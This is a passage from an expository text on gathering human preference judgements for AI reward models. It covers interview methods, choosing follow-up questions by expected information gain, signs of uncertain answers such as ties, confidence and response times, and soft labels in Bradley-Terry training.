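| Rater | Reads "helpful" as | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Informative | B | C | C |
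| Tom | Practical | B | B | A |
| Ruth | Comforting | A | C | A |
| Majority | | B | C | A |

The majority prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each answer wins three of its six votes, so a reward model trained on these nine careful judgements with the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

Repeating the ratings next week would not show why. Ines, Tom and Ruth would each interpret "helpful" the same way as they did the first time, so each would look consistent.

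A cognitive interview has a good chance of revealing the fault. Thinking aloud, Ruth remarks that B reads like a script and that the parent must be frightened. The interviewer then follows a scripted probe and asks what she took "helpful" to mean. She says she took it to mean that the parent would feel less alone. Tom says he took it to mean that the parent would know what to do that evening. Neither of them had hesitated over the word, so they wouldn't have asked what it meant.

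The interviewer still needs to find out whether Ruth and Tom disagree about anything besides the meaning of "helpful". One way is to ask both which answer gives the parent the clearest steps to take. If both choose B, they see the answers alike and had been judging different qualities. The interviewer can then ask which quality should come first for this parent. Ruth may say that she had never thought of "helpful" as meaning practical, in which case a clearer instruction will fix the problem. Or she may say that frightened people need comfort before advice, which is a difference in values that rewording should not remove.

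The developer can now replace the single question with four, asking raters which response gives better information about the illness, which is more comforting, which offers clearer steps, and which the parent should receive overall. If a second round of interviews shows that some people judge comfort for the parent and others for the children, the developer can specify the parent. Ruth and Tom may still disagree on the last question, but their other answers now show that they disagree about priorities. The new form takes longer to fill in, so the same budget buys fewer comparisons.

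### False alarms and missed faults

Cognitive interviews can also find faults that aren't there. A participant who is asked "Did you find the word 'helpful' confusing?" may start to doubt a word they had understood, or say yes to be agreeable.

Blair and Conrad (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, compared interviewers' verdicts on their own interviews with those of independent judges who listened to them all. The interviewers and judges often disagreed about whether a participant had a problem with a question. Some interviewers probed whenever they saw fit, and others only when a participant showed a specific sign of trouble. The second group found fewer problems, but the judges agreed on them more often. Probing without a sign of trouble produced false alarms.

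*Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025) reports a later experiment on the wording of the probes themselves. In it, 41 people testing a health survey heard directive probes, which name a possible problem, and 26 heard non-directive ones. The experiment linked probing to acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes whatever the question. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 67 participants, but the remedy is easy. An interviewer can ask "What did you take 'helpful' to mean?" instead of "Did you take 'helpful' to mean comforting?"

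Probing only people who show signs of trouble would be a mistake in the dementia example, because Ines, Tom and Ruth all misread each other's question with complete confidence. A sensible compromise is to ask everyone one neutral question about the most important word, and probe further only when someone hesitates or contradicts themselves. If a random half of the rater pool then uses the old instructions, the other half uses the new ones, and both give the same ratings, the old wording either had no fault or had one too small to matter.

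### Explaining the question during the interview

Some misunderstandings are too varied for any rewording to prevent. The survey researchers Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober have spent years testing an alternative they call conversational interviewing, in which interviewers may explain what a question means as they ask it. In a strictly standardised interview, an interviewer who is asked "What do you mean by furniture?" can only repeat the question or reply "Whatever it means to you."

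*Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) reviews laboratory experiments in which people answered questions about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the right answers. One person might see a receipt for an end table and another a receipt for a floor lamp, and both would say whether someone had bought furniture. The official definition excludes lamps. Almost everyone answered correctly about clear cases like the table. On ambiguous cases like the lamp, people were right 28% of the time without any explanation and 87% of the time when interviewers could volunteer one in their own words. When interviewers could explain only on request, or only by reading out the official definition, people were right between 55% and 66% of the time.

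The extra accuracy took time. In the first of these experiments, the conversational interviews lasted about three times as long as the standardised ones, partly because half the situations were ambiguous by design. Across five interview styles, each additional minute was associated with a 7% gain in accuracy.

People's circumstances were ambiguous often enough that explaining the questions changed their answers. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), professional interviewers telephoned 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardised, but a random half of the second interviews were conversational, meaning the interviewer could explain the questions. People changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when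 it was standardised. Of the purchases people listed, 95% fitted the official definitions in the conversational interviews, compared with 57% in the standardised ones. The median interview took nine minutes when conversational and five when standardised.

The government agencies behind these questions had pretested them, but many misunderstandings remained. Of 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses, 130 concerned people's own travel costs or moves they had made without professional movers, and a few extra words might have prevented most of them. By contrast, people misunderstood 15 of the 17 parts of the definition of home repairs, and a question that covered them all would be hard to follow. Similarly, a developer can improve the form if people read "helpful" in three common ways, but will need an interviewer who can explain the term if there are dozens of rare readings.

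A help button would not replace explanations volunteered by the interviewer, because people often don't ask for help. In a sample of transcribed calls from the telephone study, participants asked for only 6 of the 143 explanations they received. In a computer version of the laboratory task, people clicked for a definition in 83% of ambiguous cases when the instructions stressed that they needed it to understand correctly, but in only 23% when the instructions merely mentioned that definitions were available. However, volunteering explanations often wastes time, since 108 of the 143 left the answer unchanged.

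All these questions had factual answers. Conrad and Schober warned in 2000 against extending the results to opinions, because an interviewer who explains a word like "approve" might influence the answer. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) tested both kinds of question in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*. They asked 490 people the same five opinion questions and five factual questions twice in one call. On the opinion questions, people changed 27.8% of their answers when the second round included explanations and 19.7% when it didn't. The second round took 3.4 minutes with explanations and 2.4 without.

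Hubbard and colleagues take the extra changes as a sign of better understanding, but the evidence is weaker than it was for purchases, because an opinion can't be checked against a list of things bought. Most of the extra changes came when interviewers explained the labels on the answer scale. One explanation defined "extremely risky" driving as driving that causes an accident every time, which would push almost anyone towards a milder answer. The overall pattern held when that question was excluded, but a definition like this can change an answer without making it a better account of what the person thinks.

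Developers can limit this danger by separating the words that set the task from the words that express a participant's values. If a participant asks whether to judge the comfort of the parent or the children, the interviewer can tell them, because the developer decides what the task is. If the participant asks whether upsetting a nine-year-old counts as harm, the interviewer should ask what the participant would count as harm and record the reply, because giving a definition would replace the judgement that the interview is meant to collect.

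## Deciding which follow-up question to ask

Suppose a participant reads the two answers about the father with dementia and says, "I prefer A. It's more respectful." The interviewer could ask what she means by "respectful," what makes A more respectful, or whether she would still prefer A if the children were older. There is time for only a few of these questions, since each one leaves less time for other topics.

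### Four kinds of follow-up

| Kind | What the interviewer might ask | What the reply can add |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "Respectful towards whom?" | What the participant meant by a word |
| Elaboration | "What makes it more respectful?" | The feature of the answer behind the choice |
| Example | "Can you think of a time when someone handled news like this well?" | A real case behind a general value |
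| Edge case | "What if the father still drives the children to school?" | The point where a rule stops applying |

The interviewer can choose a follow-up question by looking for what is missing from the participant's answer. Clarification usually comes first, because there is no point asking why A respects the father if the participant meant that it respects the children. If her meaning is clear but her reason isn't, the interviewer can ask her to elaborate. Asking for an example helps when she speaks only in generalities, and raising an edge case helps when she has stated a rule that sounds too broad. Edge cases should come late, though, because they introduce new considerations. Once the interviewer has mentioned the school run, nobody can tell whether the participant would have thought of it herself.

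Proposing a meaning, as in "So you mean respectful towards the father?", invites the same automatic yes as a directive probe. In an experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot sorted people's survey answers into categories and asked them to confirm its choices. When people gave reasons for their view of the economy, they confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 67%. The coders may have made some mistakes, but people also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it fitted 10% to 40% of answers.

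### Expected information gain

An interviewer can also choose by calculation. The usual measure is expected information gain, which goes back to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It is the amount by which a question should reduce the interviewer's uncertainty about the participant, averaged over the answers she might give:

Expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

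The unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or of any two possibilities that seem equally likely. If one possibility has probability p and the other 1 − p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the interviewer has two explanations for the participant's choice. Either she wants the family to ask the father before telling the children, or she just likes short answers. The two are equally likely, so the interviewer's uncertainty is 1 bit. The interviewer could ask, "If B suggested asking the father first and A didn't, would you switch to B?" Someone who cares about asking the father would say yes with probability 0.9, and someone who likes short answers with probability 0.1.

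If the participant says yes, the interviewer should be 90% sure of the first explanation, and if she says no, 90% sure of the second. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

Now suppose the interviewer asks, "Do you usually keep family news private?" The probability of a yes might be 0.6 under the first explanation and 0.4 under the second. Either answer leaves the interviewer only 60% sure of one explanation, with 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.03 bits. If the answers to such weak questions were independent, an interviewer would need to ask about 25 of them, on average, to become as sure as they would be after asking only the first question.

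Questions about widely shared values often do even worse. For "Should a chatbot respect an ill person's wishes?", the probability of a yes might be 0.95 under one explanation and 0.90 under the other, so the expected gain is less than 0.01 bits.

A question can have an unpredictable answer and still be uninformative. If the participant doesn't care whether an answer says "father" or "dad", she may pick either one when asked, so the interviewer can't predict her choice but learns nothing from it. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a game in which a player has to identify a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is uncertain, but it would be nearly as uncertain if the player already knew who the person was. They put the question's expected information gain at 0.01 bits, compared with 0.80 for "Is this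 person European?" A program that chooses questions only by how uncertain their answers are will tend to ask about subjects on which people have non-attitudes.

The calculation can only distinguish between explanations that someone has already thought of. If the participant preferred A because B's sample sentences sounded false, neither hypothesis is right, and the calculation won't reveal the real reason, but asking "What makes it more respectful?" might. The probabilities are also guesses, and the measure treats all uncertainty about the hypotheses alike, including uncertainty that would never affect how a chatbot should reply. An interviewer could use open questions to find possible explanations, then calculate which edge case best separates them.

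### Letting a program choose

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that calculates expected information gain during a conversation about news articles. The system is Bayesian, meaning it keeps a set of probabilities about the person and revises them after each answer.

The language model GPT-4 listed ten features that might affect which articles someone wants to read, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A separate statistical program then assumed that each participant gave each feature an unknown weight. Each question offered two options with two features apiece, and the program picked the pair of options with the highest expected gain from the 990 possible pairs. GPT-4 turned that pair into an ordinary question with a made-up article for each option. After the participant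 chose, the program used the Bradley-Terry formula to update the weights and selected the next question.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The researchers measured how much the predictions of these choices improved over the conversation, giving more credit for early improvement. When the statistical program made the predictions, the questions it had chosen worked better than pairwise questions that GPT-4 had chosen without calculating.

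GPT-4 made far better predictions from conversations with open-ended questions than from pairwise questions of either kind. The calculated questions did best overall only when combined with the statistical program's predictions, and that program couldn't read open-ended answers. So the full system did best partly because it used the answers well. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a useful check, running the same prediction method on questions picked at random. Any advantage over that version must come from the choice of questions.

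Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features. These rankings predicted people's choices less well than the weights the program had learned. Similarly, participants in the kidney interviews could say which facts mattered more but not by how much.

*GUIDE* (2026), a newer system, is less restricted to pairs. It scores several types of question, including questions that ask for a rule, by expected information gain, and a language model words only the highest-scoring one. GUIDE can also update its probabilities from free-text statements, and it can look ahead to check whether a question that reveals little would lead to a more revealing one. This is closer to real interviewing, where the interviewer chooses between kinds of question as well as between cases.

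### Asking a model to pick the most informative question

Calculating which follow-up question would be most informative takes effort, and most chatbots that conduct interviews skip it. Instead, the developer instructs the model to ask whatever would be most informative. The resulting question can perform much worse than a calculated one, though it may look just as carefully chosen.

Choudhury and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions in the game Twenty Questions, using a second language model that knew the secret item to give the answers. GPT-4o identified the right celebrity in 86% of games when a program calculated the expected information gain of each candidate question. The success rate was 50% when GPT-4o was given the candidate questions and told to pick the most informative, and 45% when it had no list of candidates. For animals, the three success rates were 93%, 70% and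 45%.

Twenty Questions suits this kind of calculation because most answers are plain facts. The researchers also tried five multiple-choice questions about taste in films, with a language model playing each of 200 users. Calculating the full expected gain still helped, but picking the question with the least predictable answer did no better than telling the model to ask something informative. One would expect this if people's answers about taste are noisy, though the noise here came from simulated users.

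Models newer than GPT-4o may choose better questions unaided, but the problem remains. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) reports training a small language model to imitate a program that calculates. After training, the model needed 3.4 attempts in a word-guessing game, down from 32, and it beat the strongest published language-model results on the two tasks where a comparison was possible. The skill didn't carry over to a new type of task, so a model trained this way on films could not be relied on to interview people about family illness.

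### An early test with 388 people

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reported the first substantial test of such interviews with real people. The researchers called their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). They instructed GPT-4 to learn what each person wanted by asking the "most informative" question it could, given the conversation so far, and GPT-4 chose each question without any calculation. After five minutes of questions, the person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the conversation.

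The 388 people each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Li and colleagues compared three types of question. For the loaf of bread, they looked like this:

- An invented case to judge, such as stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, to feed a family.
- A yes-or-no question, such as whether stealing is ethical if you could pay but the shop is closed.
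- An open-ended question, such as how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing.

People could add as much as they liked to any reply. One person answered no to the question about the closed shop and explained that breaking in would damage it. That reason could help predict other cases, which a bare "no" would not.

In all three subjects, some people received no questions and instead had up to five minutes to write a paragraph describing their preferences. For articles only, one more group labelled randomly chosen articles, and another labelled articles that a program had selected to cover a wide range of topics. Open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than either kind of labelling. This is encouraging for interviews, but the labels recorded whether a person would read a single article, not which of two chatbot answers they preferred.

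The evidence is weaker for the moral questions, which are closer to what a developer wants to know. For the question about the loaf of bread, the conversations improved GPT-4's predictions compared with having no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions did somewhat better than written paragraphs, but none of the three types of question had a statistically significant advantage over the paragraphs, the only baseline for this subject. The comparison involved 121 people, or about 30 per method. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The result leaves open whether an interview reveals more about someone's moral views than five minutes of their own writing.

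Follow-up questions should help because people overestimate how much of their views they have written down. Those who wrote paragraphs about the loaf of bread rated how well they had covered their views at 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. For articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", an inconsistency an interviewer could have caught by asking about a single edge case.

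Li and colleagues also tried replacing people with language models that played assigned characters. The methods ranked in much the same order with simulated people as with real ones for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions. Developers should therefore be cautious about using simulated conversations, like those in the film study, to choose an interview method for moral topics.

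GATE doesn't test whether it helps to adapt questions to a person's earlier replies. People who talked to GPT-4 answered different questions from people who wrote a paragraph, and GPT-4 also adapted its questions to their replies. Even if the conversations did better, asking everyone the same list of good questions might have worked just as well. Testing this requires comparing an adaptive interview with a fixed one.

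### What a follow-up adds to an answer

In July 2024, Barari and colleagues randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to three versions of a survey about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their job. One group got no follow-ups, one got the confirmation questions described above, and one got requests for more detail or a more relevant answer. For example, the chatbot might ask someone in the third group who wrote "inflation" which aspect of it mattered most. It could ask only one follow-up per survey question.

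Coders judged the quality of each answer without knowing which group it came from. On the two opinion topics together, asking for more detail raised the share of specific answers and the share that gave reasons by 34 to 51 percentage points, depending on the measure and the statistical controls. The answers did not become more complete or relevant, partly because nearly all of them were already relevant. The survey took six minutes instead of three. A few more people dropped out when the chatbot asked follow-ups, although the paper is inconsistent about which kind of follow-up caused this.

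These gains show that asking a second question helps, but not that tailoring it does. The comparison group got no follow-up, and the chatbot asked for more after at least 96% of first answers, so it rarely had to decide whether a follow-up was worthwhile. A form that always asked "Can you tell me more about that?" might have produced much of the improvement.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed American homeowners about replacing windows and doors. An AI interviewer running on GPT-5.1 questioned 139 people aloud and chose its follow-ups based on their replies. Another 154 people recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same platform. The researchers randomly assigned people to these two groups. Professional human moderators interviewed a separately recruited third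 group of 24 people.

The fixed questions were thorough. One asked people to describe their whole purchase, from what prompted it to how they felt afterwards, and listed the points to cover. The AI interviewer had the same points as objectives, so the two groups differed mainly in whether people were asked follow-up questions.

| | Adaptive, AI | Fixed | Adaptive, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 139 | 154 | 24 |
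| Average minutes of participant's speech | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Average words | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Different customer needs found | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Cost per interview | $33.33 | $33.33 | $163.33 |
| Cost per need | $19 | $27 | $36 |
| Accuracy in predicting ratings (0 to 1) | 0.743 | 0.742 | Not tested |
| Pairs of claims predicted in the right order | 67% | 67% | Not tested |

The AI interviewer's follow-ups drew out more than fixed questions did. When discussing the purchase, people covered an average of 7.3 of nine themes, compared with 5.9 in the fixed interviews, and they still covered more after the researchers accounted for the length of their answers. A set of 24 AI interviews contained about 112 different needs, compared with 109 for human moderators and 76 for fixed questions. This should be useful to companies that want to know what their customers care about, and to developers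 looking for considerations that a rating form has missed.

However, the count of needs is probably too high. A language model extracted the needs and a program grouped similar ones, but many near-duplicates remained. For example, "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" and "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" count as two needs. People who talk for longer have more chances to rephrase the same need, so some of the adaptive interviews' lead may come from counting the same need more than once.

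The way costs were counted also favors adaptive interviews. Each $33.33 consists of $10 for the participant, $3.33 for the recruitment service and a $20 fee for the AI interview platform. The researchers charged the same fee to the fixed interviews because they ran on the same platform, but a fixed interview needs only software that plays a question and records the reply. If that software were free, the fixed interviews would have cost about $11 per need, less than the $19 for the adaptive ones. The figure for human interviews leaves out the extra cost of people who failed to turn up, which was one reason the researchers fell short of the 30 interviews they had planned.

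### Richer answers that predict no better

The last two rows of the table matter most for training an AI model. Deng and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each person in the two randomised groups, a language model that reads what the person has said and predicts their answers to new questions. It therefore works much like a verbal reward model. The new questions were about two mailed advertisements, two commercials and two sets of marketing claims, none of which had come up in the interviews.

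Twins built from adaptive interviews predicted people's ratings no better than twins built from fixed ones. An accuracy of 0.743 means the predictions were off by an average of about one point on a five-point scale. When ranking claims, both sets of twins put 67% of pairs in the same order as the person did, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups were large enough that a substantial advantage for either kind of interview would probably have shown up.

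Both sets of twins did somewhat better than twins given only basic facts about the person and their home, though the adaptive group's improvements in ratings and rankings were small and could be due to chance. The gains may not come entirely from the interviews, because both sets were also given people's answers to personality-style questionnaires, on subjects such as how much they care about price.

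An interview can contain more information without improving predictions. The two studies measure richness by properties of the text, such as the number of themes, the amount of detail or the variety of words, while expected information gain concerns the interviewer's beliefs about the person. If someone says that inflation is the country's biggest problem and then adds that groceries are too expensive, the answer is more specific, but it may reveal almost nothing about how that person will vote, because most people who complain about inflation would say the same. Barari and colleagues found a hint of this. The follow-up replies contained a wider range of words, but those words were no more distinctive of the individual than those in unprobed answers.

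Deng and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing people's explanations of their ratings with their twins' explanations. Predictions were better when people's reasons could be traced to their interviews, but a conversation about buying windows often didn't cover what the person would notice in a commercial. People also reacted to the advertisements quickly and intuitively, while their twins weighed them up. More follow-ups about past decisions would not obviously fix either problem.

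Accuracy did improve when the researchers gave each twin in the adaptive group the person's reaction to one advertisement, including their rating and reasons. Accuracy on the other advertisement of the same type rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a gain nearly four times as large as the interview and questionnaires together had produced over basic facts. Much of this gain may have come from learning whether someone gives generous or harsh scores, because a similar hint about ranking claims made no clear difference.

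People may judge a reply about dementia more deliberately than an advertisement for windows, and their stated reasons would then be a better guide. Deng and colleagues' result doesn't rule that out, but it does put the burden of proof on adaptive interviews, since fixed ones are simpler and make people easier to compare. If an AI interviewer raises the school run with only 40 of 200 participants, the developer doesn't know what the other 160 think about it. A reasonable design would ask everyone the same opening questions and few edge cases, and save adaptive follow-ups for when a participant's reply leaves two different predictions open. The edge cases should resemble requests the chatbot will receive. If the developer wants to predict how a participant would judge an answer about a friend's cancer, showing her one and asking why she likes or dislikes it would probably reveal more than a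 fifth question about respect.

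## Recognising uncertain answers

When a participant says "A, I suppose", she may barely care which answer the parent receives, or she may care a great deal and find the choice hard. An interviewer who notices a weakly held answer can ask a follow-up question, and the developer can avoid training on the answer as if it were a firm view. Interviewers can look for several signs, but none is reliable on its own.

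### "Don't know" and ties

One way to identify doubt is to offer a "don't know" option. Many survey researchers favoured this because they expected it to keep out answers from people who had no real opinion. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested this idea with nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were most likely to choose the option, and offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. This suggests that some people chose it to avoid the work of forming or reporting an opinion.

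That became the conventional view, but *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues for reassessing it. The earlier evidence came from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990, and the newer paper accepts only that people may avoid effort on certain issues. Neither paper studied paid raters, who have an obvious incentive to choose an option that ends the task sooner.

When a participant says "don't know", the interviewer can ask what makes the question hard. A participant who answers "I don't know what a nine-year-old understands about dementia" is missing a fact, while one who answers "I've never thought about it" may not have a view yet. Asking this after every "don't know" also keeps that answer from being the quickest way to get past a question.

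A tie should mean that someone compared two answers and found neither better. A developer who discards ties loses a lot of data. Ties made up 18% of the usable judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that they made up 26% in MultiPref, a public dataset of chatbot answers with four ratings per pair.

There is good evidence that ties contain information, at least on average. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models. The more closely matched two models were, the more often people chose a tie, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. But an individual tie can hide strong feelings. *EditReward* (2025), a paper on AI image editing, points out that one image may follow the instructions better while the other looks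 better. Ruth might similarly call A and B equal because A is more comforting and B is more practical. Another person might choose a tie because they didn't understand either answer.

### Asking how sure someone is

Raters often mark whether one answer is "slightly" or "much" better, which records the strength of their preference. Interviewers can ask, "How sure are you?" to learn how confident a person is in that preference, since someone can be completely sure that one answer is slightly better.

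Low confidence may also reflect a trade-off. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pieces of AI-generated music on sound quality and on how well each piece followed instructions. Raters were more confident, on average, when they preferred the same piece on both. A participant torn between comfort and practical help may hold both values firmly but not know how to rank them, so a follow-up question about her priorities would be more useful than discarding her answer.

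The three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that people may repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether information about preference strength improves a reward model. They paired a "clear" preference with a "slight" one from the same rater, then trained the model to give the clear one a larger score gap. Because they compared ratings only within one person, they didn't have to assume that everybody means the same thing by "slight".

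The model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 52.6 to 53.2, a difference that could easily be chance. A third of the ratings had no suitable partner, which limited what the method could learn. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) offers more favourable evidence. It used a "scaled" version of Bradley-Terry training, which gives more weight to stronger stated preferences, because this version had beaten the ordinary one in earlier work.

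Confidence can't reveal a misunderstanding either, since Ines, Tom and Ruth had no doubts about what "helpful" meant.

### What a slow answer means

Software can record response times at almost no cost, and psychologists have long found that people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that continues until it reaches a threshold for one option. If v is the strength of the preference for A and a is the height of the threshold, then:

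P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh(av) rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is v/a, so choices and times together measure the strength of the preference.

Suppose a is 1. When v rises from 2 to 3, the chance of choosing A barely changes, from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 units. Response times therefore help an interviewer tell a strong preference from a very strong one. They barely help to tell a mild preference from none, because someone with a 60% chance of choosing A takes, on average, 99% as long as someone who is indifferent.

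The experiments in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) fit this pattern. On synthetic data, response times improved estimates of strong preferences but made little difference for weak ones. In simulations fitted to participants in three existing datasets, response times made it easier to find each person's favourite option. The researchers warn that the method needs reliable times, which may be hard to get from online workers whose attention varies.

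Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to people who disagree in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose 60 raters mildly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. A gets more clicks, but the average preference may favour B once strength is counted. Echenique and colleagues proved that response times can recover this average even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once. Their main proof assumes that all raters share the same threshold, so no one answers slowly just because they are more cautious than others. They tested the method on synthetic data and on people's choices between money now and money later.

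Response time was a poor measure of preference strength in real ratings of chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length, but the reward model they trained this way scored 47.2 on RewardBench 2, compared with 52.6 for ordinary training and 47.7 for a version given random preference strengths. Response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.05 with agreement among raters, so a slow answer was a much better sign of a long text than of a hard choice. The recorded time also included answering extra questions and writing justifications, so a simpler form might give a better signal.

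An interviewer could improve on this by asking the participant to say when she has finished reading, and timing only what follows. Even then, she might pause because she is remembering her own father's illness, or answer quickly because she isn't paying attention.

### Hedges, and what would change the answer

Interviews also record how participants word their answers. A language model could search transcripts for signs of uncertainty like "I guess" and "maybe", but people use these phrases for other reasons too, such as politeness. "It depends whether the father knows his diagnosis" sounds hesitant, but it states a condition, and the participant may hold a firm view about what to do in either case.

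The kidney interviews included too few choices to show whether the hedged ones were less stable. A developer could check this by asking participants to repeat some hedged and unhedged judgements a few days later. Without that check, it makes more sense to respond to a hedge by asking another question than by giving the answer less weight.

The interviewer can also ask, "What would change your mind?" A participant who says "If B suggested asking the father first" has given a condition the interviewer can test. Someone who can't name anything may have no real preference, but they may also hold an absolute principle or, as Irving and Askell feared, have good judgment but struggle to explain it. Given Wu's experiment, a fluent reply doesn't guarantee a real preference either.

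It is safer to change the case and see whether the participant's answer changes. Her preference is probably firm if she keeps choosing A when the children are older, when the father is sicker and when B is shorter, but probably not if she switches after a trivial change in wording.

### Doubt or disagreement

A 60–40 split, like the 73–27 split on the dementia answers, may come from raters who are all unsure or from two groups with firm and opposite views. Repeated ratings could distinguish these cases. A developer might reasonably leave the choice open if raters are unsure, but offer different users different answers if the raters firmly disagree.

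Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, another public dataset. By their definition, raters disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers classified examples by hand, allowing several causes for each pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
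| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. This is a strong argument against treating every minority vote as noise, but it doesn't show that the preferences were firm. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts rather than asking the raters. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a plausible cause is easy to find. The researchers also excluded pairs on which every rater had chosen a tie or a slight preference, where doubt is most likely.

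They then tested whether reward models could detect disagreement, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's vote instead of the majority's.

Zhang and colleagues did better by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. It learned from the full spread of ratings, counting a small difference between two scores as a tie, a larger one as a slight preference and a still larger one as a strong preference. On MultiPref, it identified disputed requests with an AUROC of 0.615 and predicted choices about as accurately as a model trained the ordinary way (66.4% against 66.3%). It can therefore help an interviewer find disputed requests, but it will miss many of them, and the interviewer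 still has to find out why people disagree.

### What to do with a doubtful answer

The developer can drop an uncertain answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, leaving out slight preferences reduced the data from 673 choices to 291. The finished reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which is little evidence of how well it would predict slight ones. Similarly, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that dropping ties from evaluations makes differences between models look easier to detect than they are.

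Asking a person to compare the same two responses again can show whether they are still unsure, but measuring how unsure they are takes many more answers. If they would choose one response 60% of the time, estimating that figure to within ten percentage points takes about 100 independent answers. Few people would judge the same pair 100 times, so a developer would have to combine answers from many people, which makes it hard to distinguish each person's doubt from disagreement between people.

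More information helps if the participant is missing a fact. The interviewer could explain what nine-year-olds usually understand about dementia, repeat the question, and keep both answers, because most of the chatbot's users won't have heard the explanation. If the participant is unsure how to weigh honesty against comfort, no fact will settle the question, and a long briefing may simply persuade her.

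The remaining option is to record the doubt in a soft label. A hard label records only "A", while a soft label might record "A, 60%". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes getting soft labels by pooling several people's votes or by asking people for probabilities. These methods aren't equivalent, because a participant who says she is "60% sure" of A might still choose A every time.

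### How a soft label changes the scores

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the score gap that matches any probability p:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 60% preference, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Standard training makes the observed choices as likely as possible, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a lone hard label for A keeps pushing the scores apart, though ever more weakly. With a soft label, the push is 0.6 minus the predicted probability of A, so it disappears at 0.41 and reverses beyond that:

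| Score gap | Predicted chance of A | Push from a hard label | Push from a 60% soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.35 |

If the dataset includes 60 separate clicks on A and 40 on B, training on hard labels also settles at a gap of 0.41. The problem arises when a developer collects only one click per pair, or replaces the hundred clicks with a single majority vote for A. In practice, similar pairs with different results also limit the gap, as does stopping training after a limited number of steps.

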